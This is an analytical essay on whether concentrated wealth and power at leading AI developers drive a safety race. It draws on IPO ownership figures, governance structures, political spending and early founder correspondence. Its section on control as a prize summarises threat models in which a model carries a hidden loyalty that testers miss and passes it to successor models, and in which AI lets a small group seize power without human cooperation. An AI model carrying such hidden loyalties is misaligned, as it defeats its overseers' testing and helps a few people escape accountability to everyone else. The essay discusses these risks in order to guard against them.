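# How concentrated wealth and power among leading AI developers drive the race between them

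## The argument and the notions it rests on

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their founders, staff and investors stand to gain very large fortunes and unusual influence if their company stays ahead. Some people in the debate over AI governance argue that these rewards, together with competition, push every such company to take more risk than the companies would accept if they could decide together. This pattern, in which each developer speeds up or takes more risk because of what its rivals do or may do, is usually called race dynamics.

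### The companies and their work

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability so far. At the end of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fit that description most clearly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scores models on an index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index on 27 October, but three weeks later three other models ranked above it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon next.

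Which companies belong to the group is partly a matter of judgment. In August, a model from SpaceX's AI division, formerly the company xAI, scored within two points of the leading model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Several Chinese companies are close behind, mostly with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the gap in days. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both figures compare only public models, and a company may have had a stronger model in private for months.

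A model of this kind is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the developer adjusts these numbers until the network predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Developers also work on alignment, which means getting the model to do what they intend. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of one of its 2026 flagships, lists research on all three.

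Developers then test, for example, whether a model could help someone break into computer networks, or whether it oversteps its instructions when a task turns out to be impossible. Outside organisations do some of the testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four of them, including METR and Apollo Research, examine the company's models and safeguards.

The release decision comes last and covers whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make the model available. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, with paying subscribers and outside software developers to follow within days. Those users reach the model through OpenAI's own servers, so the company can still change it or switch it off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) draws the line between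 open and closed models at the publication of weights. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available before it published the weights on 4 November, and Artificial Analysis had already scored the model in October.

All of this takes time after the model already works, and a rival can use that time to release first.

### Five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A few people and firms stand to gain a great deal from advanced AI.
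2. Much of that gain depends on being ahead of rivals.
3. Those who gain would bear only part of the harm if something went wrong.
4. Under these conditions, competitors accept more risk than they would jointly choose.
5. The pattern shows in real decisions about testing, release and safety rules.

Premises 1 to 3 describe the developers' situation. Premise 4 is economic reasoning about anyone in that situation, so someone could accept it and still deny that AI companies are in it. Premise 5 is a claim about what the companies have done.

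The outcome in premise 4 is called a race to the bottom, in which competition leaves all developers with less safety than they would jointly choose. Even the level they would jointly choose may be too risky for everyone else. For example, five companies could end the race by agreeing on a pace that suited them all but still endangered the public. The argument concerns the risk that competition adds beyond that level.

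### Three kinds of concentration

"Concentration" in this debate can mean at least three things, and people easily shift from one meaning to another. Concentration of reward is how much of the gains from AI goes to a few people and firms. Concentration of control is the degree to which a few people can decide how the world develops, releases and uses AI. Industry concentration is how few firms compete at the frontier.

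Reward and control often go to the same people, but not always. A founder may own a tenth of a company's shares but hold most of its votes, so that the founder makes the decisions while pension funds collect much of the money. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, was writing about control when he warned in *Our principles* that power could lie with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability). He thought it much better for people at large to hold that power.

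Three imaginary cases help to show which kind of concentration could drive a race.

If one company had no competitors, and its owner were richer than anyone in history and alone decided what its models may do, all three kinds of concentration would be at their maximum. Yet there would be no race, because the owner could spend another six months on tests without being overtaken. The owner might still be reckless, out of impatience or because other people would suffer most of the damage, but a rule against racing would not prevent that.

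Competitors can race and cut corners even when little money is at stake. Suppose two university groups are trying to determine the structure of the same protein. Whichever group publishes first gets the credit and a place in the textbooks, but hardly any money. Each group may well skip a control experiment to save a month.

Finally, suppose three companies sign a binding contract under which the first to build some very powerful system must split the profits equally with the other two. The profits may be very large and the owners few, so reward is still highly concentrated. But each company gets a third whoever wins, so its shareholders earn no more by beating a rival. The contract covers only money, though. If the winner alone decides what the system does, a company that distrusts the other two still has a strong reason to come first.

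The prize, meaning the part of the reward that goes only to the leader, is therefore a better guide to the strength of the race than the size of the fortune. Suppose a company would earn $100 billion in first place and $95 billion in second. Its prize is $5 billion. A company that would earn $20 billion in first place and nothing in second has a prize of $20 billion, so it has more reason to cut corners even though it would be much poorer. Concentrated wealth feeds a race to the extent that it enlarges the prize, which can also consist of control or fame.

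### Three terms from economics

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. In a crowded restaurant, for example, the guests at each table talk louder to be heard over their neighbours, until the whole room is shouting and nobody hears any better than at the start. Everyone would prefer a calm room, but the shouting continues because guests who go quiet alone just lose their own conversation. An equilibrium can also be good, as when all drivers keep to the right.

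A shared hazard is the danger that one developer's speed creates for everyone, only part of which the developer counts when it decides. Economists would call this an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the decision. For example, suppose a tenant in a block of ten flats wants to grill on the balcony, with a one in 10,000 chance of starting a fire that would cost each of the ten households $100,000. The expected damage is $100 for the block but only $10 for the tenant. If the dinner is worth $30 to the tenant, then even a tenant who means no harm and calculates correctly will light the grill, leaving the block as a whole $70 worse off on average.

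A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit from arriving or releasing before rivals. Suppose the first baker in a new suburb gets a twenty-year lease on the only shop beside the station. Commuters will walk past that shop whatever the second baker does, so the benefit lasts. But if the second baker can rent the unit next door a month later and copy the bestselling loaf, the first baker has gained only one good month. Similarly, a developer that leads for 93 days has a first-mover advantage only if something from those days stays with it afterwards, such as customers who find it hard to switch.

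### Where the worry comes from

The best-known early statement of the argument is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, October 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams trying to build the first true AI. Each team can finish sooner by skimping on precautions, but the less careful the winner has been, the more likely a disaster is. One team trims its precautions slightly, the others respond, and this continues until they reach a Nash equilibrium, "possibly one of very high danger". The model assumes that finishing first brings a large advantage and that skimping makes disaster more likely. These assumptions closely resemble premises 2 and 3, so the model cannot serve as evidence for either.

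Money plays no special part in the 2013 report by Armstrong and colleagues. They assume that each team values its own success and use "enmity" for how much it minds a rival's success. The teams could be companies, governments or academic groups. The idea that private fortunes in particular contribute to the race came from other sources, including the developers.

OpenAI set out its founding principles in a Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote that it feared the late stage of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building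 AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. The Charter also commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

The promise is loose, because OpenAI would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and leave the details to case-by-case agreements. The same document commits the company to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since it argues that advocacy alone would achieve too little. That reason may be sound, but any developer worried about the race can give it, and if they all do, they all keep racing. Altman's principles of April 2026 contain no pledge to stop competing, and mention only periods in which OpenAI may need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further.

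OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* is more direct about money than the Charter. OpenAI explained there that it had capped its shareholders' returns partly so that it would have no incentive to capture value without limit and risk deploying something catastrophic. This shows that people inside the industry found it plausible that private reward leads developers to accept more risk, but it doesn't show that the argument is true.

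### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 would fail if most of the gains from AI went to other people. This could happen even if the companies grew enormous, because competition might push prices down to cost and leave customers with nearly all the value, or millions of small savers might own the shares. Revenue is therefore weak evidence for the premise. Assessing it requires knowing who owns the stakes, how much money remains after computing costs, and, for influence, whether a board, a court or a government can overrule the people in charge.

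Premise 2 would be false if the second- and third-placed developers did about as well as the leader, as one would expect if customers switched easily and followers could copy cheaply. But executives act on the prize they expect, so a company whose executives wrongly believe that the winner takes everything will race just as hard as if they were right. Evidence on actual profits can show that the premise is false about the market, but executives may still believe it, and their belief is enough to start a race.

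One objection to premise 3 is that a catastrophe would kill the executives too, so they already have every reason to be careful. This is a fair point, but it shows only that they count their own loss, as does the tenant with the grill, who also lives in the building. The objection succeeds if fear for themselves keeps them to the level of risk the public would choose, which depends on how likely they think disaster is. For smaller harms, the question is whether liability, insurance and regulation make the developer pay the full cost. Even strict liability is limited, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

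Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, contrast AI developers with drug makers. Drug makers compete hard and are under great pressure to reach the market early, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators demand extensive tests before sale, unsafe drugs bring lawsuits, and doctors prefer medicines with a track record. Grey and Segerie argue that AI developers face few such restraints. If that is wrong or stops being true, premise 3 is false and the argument no longer supports its conclusion, even if the fortunes remain as large.

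Premise 4 can fail even when all three conditions hold. It assumes that working safely slows a developer down. If careful work also makes a model more useful, or if customers can recognise a safe model and will pay for it, a developer that wants to win has reason to be careful. OpenAI has made a related claim, that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. Competitors who meet repeatedly may also hold each other to an informal truce, as shopkeepers sometimes do by all closing on Sundays. Formal models can show when these outcomes are possible, and experiments can show whether people reach them.

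Premise 5 is probably the hardest to test, because testing it requires knowing whether a developer shortened its tests, moved a date or loosened a rule only because of a rival. A quick release doesn't prove this, since the tests may have been good and the model harmless. It would count against the premise if testing times held steady as rivals caught up, or if companies regularly held back finished models while competitors released theirs. But better tools can shorten a test without weakening it, and a company that holds back a model may just lack computing power. Companies' stated motives are also unreliable evidence, since a company may blame rivals to excuse its choices or say it waited for safety to improve its image.

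## Who gains money from leading in AI, and how much

The best evidence that a few people and firms stand to gain a great deal (premise 1) comes from Anthropic. The company first sold shares to the general public in November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO), and US law required it to publish details of its ownership. OpenAI is still private and has disclosed much less.

### What the companies are worth

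Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the company at about $1.5 trillion at that price on a fully diluted basis, which counts existing shares and those the company has promised, many of them to staff. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, values the company at $1.27 trillion at that close, counting only existing shares. Including the promised shares would raise the value to about $1.75 trillion. By 23 November the share price had fallen to $87.64.

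SpaceX, which now includes xAI, went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Smith, 2026). Smith gives no basis for that number, so the comparison with Anthropic is rough. The valuation also covers rockets and satellite internet, so it is a poor measure of what investors think the AI is worth. Elon Musk is by far the largest shareholder, and a 1% stake was worth $17.7 billion at that valuation.

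The figure usually given for OpenAI's value is $1.25 trillion. Smith calls it an IPO target, but HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) describes it as the value in a private funding round, including the new money. By early November, investors had committed about $11 billion of the $20 billion OpenAI wanted. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a month later the company was still struggling to close the round because backers doubted the valuation. The $1.25 trillion is therefore an asking price. In June, OpenAI's most recent private round had valued it at $852 billion, according to *OpenAI Files for IPO, One Week After Rival Anthropic* (Torres, 2026).

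### Who owns the shares

Anthropic's seven founders each hold 237 to 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the 20 November price of $85, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Each founder also sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering, for roughly $280 million.

The staff as a group own more than the founders. At the first day's close, the two groups together held about $433 billion, of which roughly $270 billion was the staff's. Cameron found in the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and 1.1 billion other share awards. At a share price of $83, an average option was worth about $80. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, cites estimates by the investment firm Hill that non-founder employees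 had an average of more than $44 million each at the offer price, and that 598 of them had at least $100 million.

Hill also estimated that up to 2,800 of the roughly 5,300 employees had more than $10 million, so the median employee had about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. Most of the difference comes from when people joined. Smith reproduces a breakdown by Andrew Benson that assumes the company is worth $2 trillion. In it, some 3,000 people hired in 2026 have $10 million to $20 million each, while those hired by the end of 2024 average more than $100 million. At $1.5 trillion, these holdings would be about a quarter smaller. All of these figures are model estimates, because the filings give totals for staff and not each person's holding.

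Amazon and Google have the largest stakes in Anthropic, together worth $316 billion on 20 November, more than twice the founders' $142 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the venture firm Iconiq put in more than $6 billion starting in 2025 and has a stake worth more than $26 billion. Cameron reports that Sound Ventures, another venture firm, turned $435 million into about $7 billion. No venture firm owns more than 5 percent of Anthropic.

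On a fully diluted count, the founders and staff own about a quarter of Anthropic, and Amazon and Google own about a fifth. Many of Amazon's and Google's gains go to their shareholders, including pension savers and people with index funds, so the money is spread more widely than the headlines about new millionaires suggest. But the argument is about the people who build and release the models, and a few thousand of them held about $370 billion at the offer price. Premise 1 therefore holds for Anthropic, though most of this money exists only on paper. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford, told Cameron that the company had "only just started making an operating profit on thin margins". If margins stay thin, customers will end up with most of the value and much of the paper wealth will disappear.

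There is less evidence on OpenAI. When it restructured in October 2025, the company announced that its nonprofit foundation held about 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and staff and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Later funding rounds will have changed those shares. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. A chief executive can evidently compete very hard without a large shareholding, which is some evidence against founders' fortunes being the main cause of the race.

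The founders of Google and Meta have older fortunes, built mostly on advertising. Mark Zuckerberg owned roughly 13 percent of Meta in 2025, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together owned about 6 percent of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Nobody can say exactly how much of either company's share price now depends on AI. All three would stay very rich if their companies' AI models fell behind, unless the companies also lost their advertising business to AI.

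### From a share grant to the next model

Technology companies give skilled employees much of their pay in shares. A grant typically vests over about four years, so employees earn it in instalments and lose any unvested shares if they leave. Their pay therefore depends on what the company is worth several years after they join.

A private company's shares have no daily price. Their price changes mainly when investors agree to buy new shares, and what investors offer depends partly on revenue and partly on how the company's latest model compares with competitors' models. If OpenAI closed its round at $1.25 trillion, each existing share would be worth roughly 44 percent more than in the $852 billion round. If a competitor released a much better model the week before, investors might well offer less. Employees who own shares therefore have a direct interest in how good their company's newest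 model looks during the next round.

Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. Caproasia cites February 2026 reports that Anthropic was planning one at a $350 billion valuation. Anyone who sold at that price missed a more than threefold rise by November, which gives their colleagues a reason to hold on to their shares.

A coming IPO strengthens the tie because staff can expect to eventually sell their shares whenever they like. It also gives executives a reason to wait for a good moment. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Altman later called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and put the IPO off to 2027, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026).

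Most holders of Anthropic shares cannot sell for up to 180 days after an IPO, and the founders cannot sell for up to 365, though large parts of both restrictions may end early, after quarterly results. Rivals will release several models in that time. The ranking of the best models can change within three weeks, as it did in autumn 2026, so an employee who can first sell in spring has good reason to care about each of those releases. Many of the people involved would profit from moving a release date to lift a share price, though none of this proves that anyone has done so.

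### What a 10 percent rise is worth

If a successful new model raised Anthropic's value by 10 percent, from $1.5 trillion to $1.65 trillion, each shareholder's stake would also be worth 10 percent more.

| Holder | Holding at $83 a share | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Founder with 1.4 percent | $21 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Employee with the average holding | $44 million | $4.4 million |
| Employee in the middle of the range | about $10 million | about $1 million |
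| Amazon | about $160 billion | about $16 billion |
| Google | about $147 billion | about $15 billion |

The founder held 1.4 percent before the offering, and the new shares have since reduced that stake to about 1.3 percent. Employees with options gain slightly more than a tenth, because the price they pay for each share stays fixed while its value rises. The median employee gains about fifteen years of a typical American worker's pay.

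Not all of the rise is a reward for beating rivals. If businesses simply want more AI, shares in all the developers may rise together, whichever one leads. But Anthropic's share price does not just follow the market. On 23 November it fell 1.4 percent while the Nasdaq, where it trades, rose roughly 6 percent. One day is weak evidence, and how much of a developer's value depends on its rank is a separate question from how many shares its staff own.

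### Suppliers that are also owners

Chip makers and cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have bought large stakes in the developers they supply. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) lists seven companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the IPO: Google, Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, the memory maker Micron, and TSMC Partners, part of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Anthropic already gets chips or computing power from five of the seven, sometimes through intermediaries.

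Money can therefore travel in a circle. A chip maker buys shares in a developer, the developer spends the cash on that company's chips, and the chip maker reports higher sales. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) calls the industry's structure "circular" for this reason and asks how a downturn would affect Americans in general.

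Some of the contracts also reward speed. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock in stages tied to the delivery and deployment of its chips, and paid $2.5 billion of that at the IPO. The faster Anthropic installs the chips, the sooner it can receive the rest of the money. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help Anthropic pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of the shares. Zinner points out that such contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The suppliers' shares also carry no vote on general matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting stock are "primarily strategic business partners".

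Amazon has the most to gain. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, and that Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models to its own business customers. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon's reported pre-tax profit included a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic stake, $12.3 billion of it because a funding round had set a higher price for Anthropic's shares.

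Cross-investment has two opposing effects on a race. It gives more companies an interest in AI growing quickly, since a supplier that owns shares in a developer profits from both its sales to the developer and the developer's growth. But it also makes some companies care less about who wins. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and has bought into Anthropic, so it gains whichever of the two is ahead. Google competes with Anthropic but owns 13.4 percent of its issued shares. If Google loses a customer to Anthropic who would have been worth $100 in profit to either company, its stake entitles it to about $13 of that profit, which reduces its loss to about $87. Google therefore gains slightly less from beating Anthropic than it would without the stake.

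### Pledges and benefit funds

One counterargument is that the winners will give the money away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in January 2026 of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and all seven of the company's founders have pledged 80 percent of their personal shares to philanthropy. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the last private share price. At the offer price a few weeks later, the pledge was worth $112 billion. If the founders keep it, each one's personal gain from a 10 percent rise in the share price falls from $2.1 billion to $420 million.

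The pledge is not binding. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They may well be sincere, but even a founder who gives away every promised dollar still decides which causes receive it, and someone who badly wants to cure malaria has a strong reason to want another $1.7 billion to spend on it. Sataua also found that a founder could donate 98 percent of the shares held at the IPO and still take part in the founders' controlling vote.

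Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a firmer commitment because the company has already put in the shares. The fund received 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the fully diluted total at the end of June, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Canelakes notes that Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a company, and that it has no timetable for payouts. In ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026), Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy welcomes the commitment but finds it hard to discuss because "it's all so abstract". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, accuses Anthropic of courting the public "while still holding control and resisting disclosure".

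Even a well-run fund of this size would barely change the incentive. Without it, the founder's $2.1 billion would have been about $2.2 billion. The fund may also grow with the share price, because the board can add another 2 percent of the company for every 50 percent rise in value above a baseline. According to press reports, the baseline is the offer price, so the first addition would come near $124.50 a share. People who hope to receive money from the fund then also want the price to rise.

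Anthropic's donation scheme also makes the share price matter more to generous employees. About half of the staff take part, and the company adds three shares for every one that longer-serving employees pledge. If one of these longer-serving employees pledges $5 million in shares, the match brings the donation to $20 million, and a 10 percent rise in the share price adds another $2 million.

OpenAI's foundation does more to spread the reward, because it already owned about a quarter of the company at the restructuring and does not depend on individuals choosing to donate. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26 percent stake would be worth $325 billion, although later share sales have probably reduced the percentage. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two companies' IPOs to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Yet if OpenAI's value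 rises 10 percent, each employee's shares still gain 10 percent, whoever owns the rest.

### Whether another billion matters

A different reply is that someone with $21 billion has little use for $2 billion more. This is surely true of spending on houses and holidays, but whether it removes the financial motive depends on how fast the value of extra money declines.

Economists often assume that a person's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same. On that assumption, an extra $1 billion adds ln(22/21), or about 0.05, for the founder with $21 billion. For an employee with $10 million, it adds ln(1,010/10), or about 4.6, roughly a hundred times as much. But a rising share price raises every holding by the same percentage, so the founder and the employee would value a 10 percent rise equally, at ln(1.1), or about 0.095.

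The reply works only if the value of money falls faster than this. Suppose satisfaction with wealth W is −1/W, which levels off as people get richer. A 10 percent rise then adds 1/(11W), so it matters about 2,000 times less to the founder than to the employee. Very rich people may well value money they spend on themselves this way. They are less likely to value money for charity this way, because the second billion for malaria can save nearly as many lives as the first. The two replies therefore partly undermine each other, because another billion matters more to the founders the more seriously they take their pledge.

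Most staff at leading AI developers are far from being billionaires. For someone hired in 2026, a good or bad year for the share price can determine whether their family ever has to work again. These employees rarely set release dates, but they run the tests, write the reports on them and argue about whether a model is ready. Wealth can also make them braver. An engineer who has sold $10 million in shares can afford to resign over a safety dispute, while one whose shares are still locked up or unvested has to weigh what leaving would cost.

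## Power as a reward, and the fear of a rival holding it

Premise 1 also covers influence, which a share price can't measure. The best guide to a founder's influence is whether a board, the shareholders or a court can overrule the founder's decisions, and whether any of them ever has.

### Who can overrule the founders

At Meta, the simplest case, Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15 percent of the company but controls more than half of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Founders usually defend such shares as protection against investors who care only about the next quarter. Meta's outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, but Zuckerberg's votes have defeated them. Elon Musk has extra votes at SpaceX, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold roughly half of the votes at Alphabet. Directors who tried to stop one of these founders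 could lose their seats at the next board election.

Founder control is common in technology. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founder control can work for or against caution, since a founder with a majority of the votes can delay a model for six months without fear of angry investors or release it tomorrow against everyone's advice.

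DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give it more independence from Google, arguing in part that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021.

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement, in which two shares decide most questions. One carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, and it belongs to a company owned by the seven founders, who have only about a tenth of the stock. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares.

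The other share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors who would balance profit against the public benefit at "key junctures". The trustees receive pay but no shares, so a higher share price does not make them richer. One of the five seats was empty when the company filed for its IPO.

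According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the original design included a safeguard that let a large enough majority of stockholders bypass the trustees, and the required majority would grow over time. If that safeguard still exists, the founders' 50.1 percent would supply much of the majority needed. The trust has chosen directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, but it has not yet clashed openly with the founders in a way that shows who would win.

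OpenAI had such a clash in 2023. The board of a nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. This was meant to let them stop the company if profit and safety conflicted. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

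The employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many also trusted Altman, and the directors had explained very little, so the employees' motives are hard to separate. A later review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis therefore did not test whether the board would halt a dangerous model. But any board that wanted to halt one would face the same difficulty, because its legal power has little effect if the staff and the main supplier of computing power can start again elsewhere.

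OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt a release. But at first, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so the foundation could overrule the company only if those directors reversed their own decisions. The restructuring also ended the cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI had once described as a guard against reckless deployment.

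### Political money

Employees have since checked an OpenAI leader again, this time over politics. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. Some employees saw the donation as their leaders' attempt to block regulation, and a group of them promised more than $200,000 to a rival committee. In June, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*), although Leading the Future had been expecting another $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely 2026) credits the staff with the reversal.

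Leading the Future's other large donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Anthropic is the best-known backer of the opposing network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says it has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and that the group cannot use the money to influence elections. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first $20 million as support for a group backing candidates. Both descriptions may be fair, because a group that receives $20 million for public education can ask its other donors to pay for campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave Public First $1 million of his own money.

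AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to a count in Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). More than a quarter of that was spent for or against Alex Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a New York seat and had co-written the state's AI safety law. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race. Public First, which backed him, spent well over half of it. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear win for either side.

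The general election went badly for both networks. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that super PACs make their record look better by backing candidates who would have won anyway. In California, *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that at least $50 million from technology companies and investors helped elect nine business-friendly Democrats to the state legislature. But political analysts quoted in KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* said that most of the wins came in safe Democratic districts.

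Lobbying costs much less. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying the federal government, OpenAI $2.22 million and Google about $6.5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, exaggerated when he told POGO (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", as the Bores race shows.

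Any one of Anthropic's founders could have paid for the whole $79 million campaign with 0.4 percent of a $21 billion stake, so lack of money did not limit it. Wealth seems to do little to win votes when the public is attentive and hostile. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

Private access may be worth more. On 29 September Amodei and Zuckerberg appeared with President Trump at the White House after a meeting on AI, and campaign filings don't record the value of such a meeting. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry's earlier donations to Trump's inauguration bought it influence over policy. But the center campaigns for limits on political money, and when a favorable policy follows a donation, the donor and the president may simply have agreed already.

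### Control of AI as the prize

Lobbying and campaign money are old forms of influence that car makers and banks also use. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a way AI could give a few people much more influence.

They start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A general who attempts a coup needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the ministries open and engineers to keep the power on. Any of these people can refuse, and many coups have failed because enough of them did. If AI systems could do their work, the plotters would no longer need human cooperation.

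Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them instead of the law. Someone inside a developer could give a model a secret loyalty that testers fail to find, and the model could pass it on when it helps to train its successors. Finally, a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computer networks. They recommend checking models for hidden loyalties and giving several independent parties access to the strongest capabilities.

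In 2023 OpenAI's employees decided who ran the company, and in 2026 they helped to change its president's mind about a donation. They could because OpenAI could not build models without them. As AI does more of a developer's research, a threat to resign matters less, and a founder who has already outvoted the shareholders has one fewer group to persuade.

If this kind of control is possible, the winner of the race could gain power as well as profit. A company that comes second in an ordinary market can still make good money, but here it may have to live under the winner's rules.

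There are good reasons to doubt that a company could seize power. Its data centres stand on some government's territory and draw power from that country's grid, and the company has no army to defend them. Presidents and generals, whom Davidson and colleagues also consider, start much closer to absolute power. A lead of a few months may also be too short, unless AI speeds up research so much that the leader pulls away. But a founder who believes that a rival company could seize power will still hurry.

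### Fear of the other founders

The best evidence for such fear comes from private messages that became public through Musk's dispute with OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop advanced AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit later that year, so neither could expect to make a fortune from it. This makes the stated motive more believable than one given in a company's public announcement.

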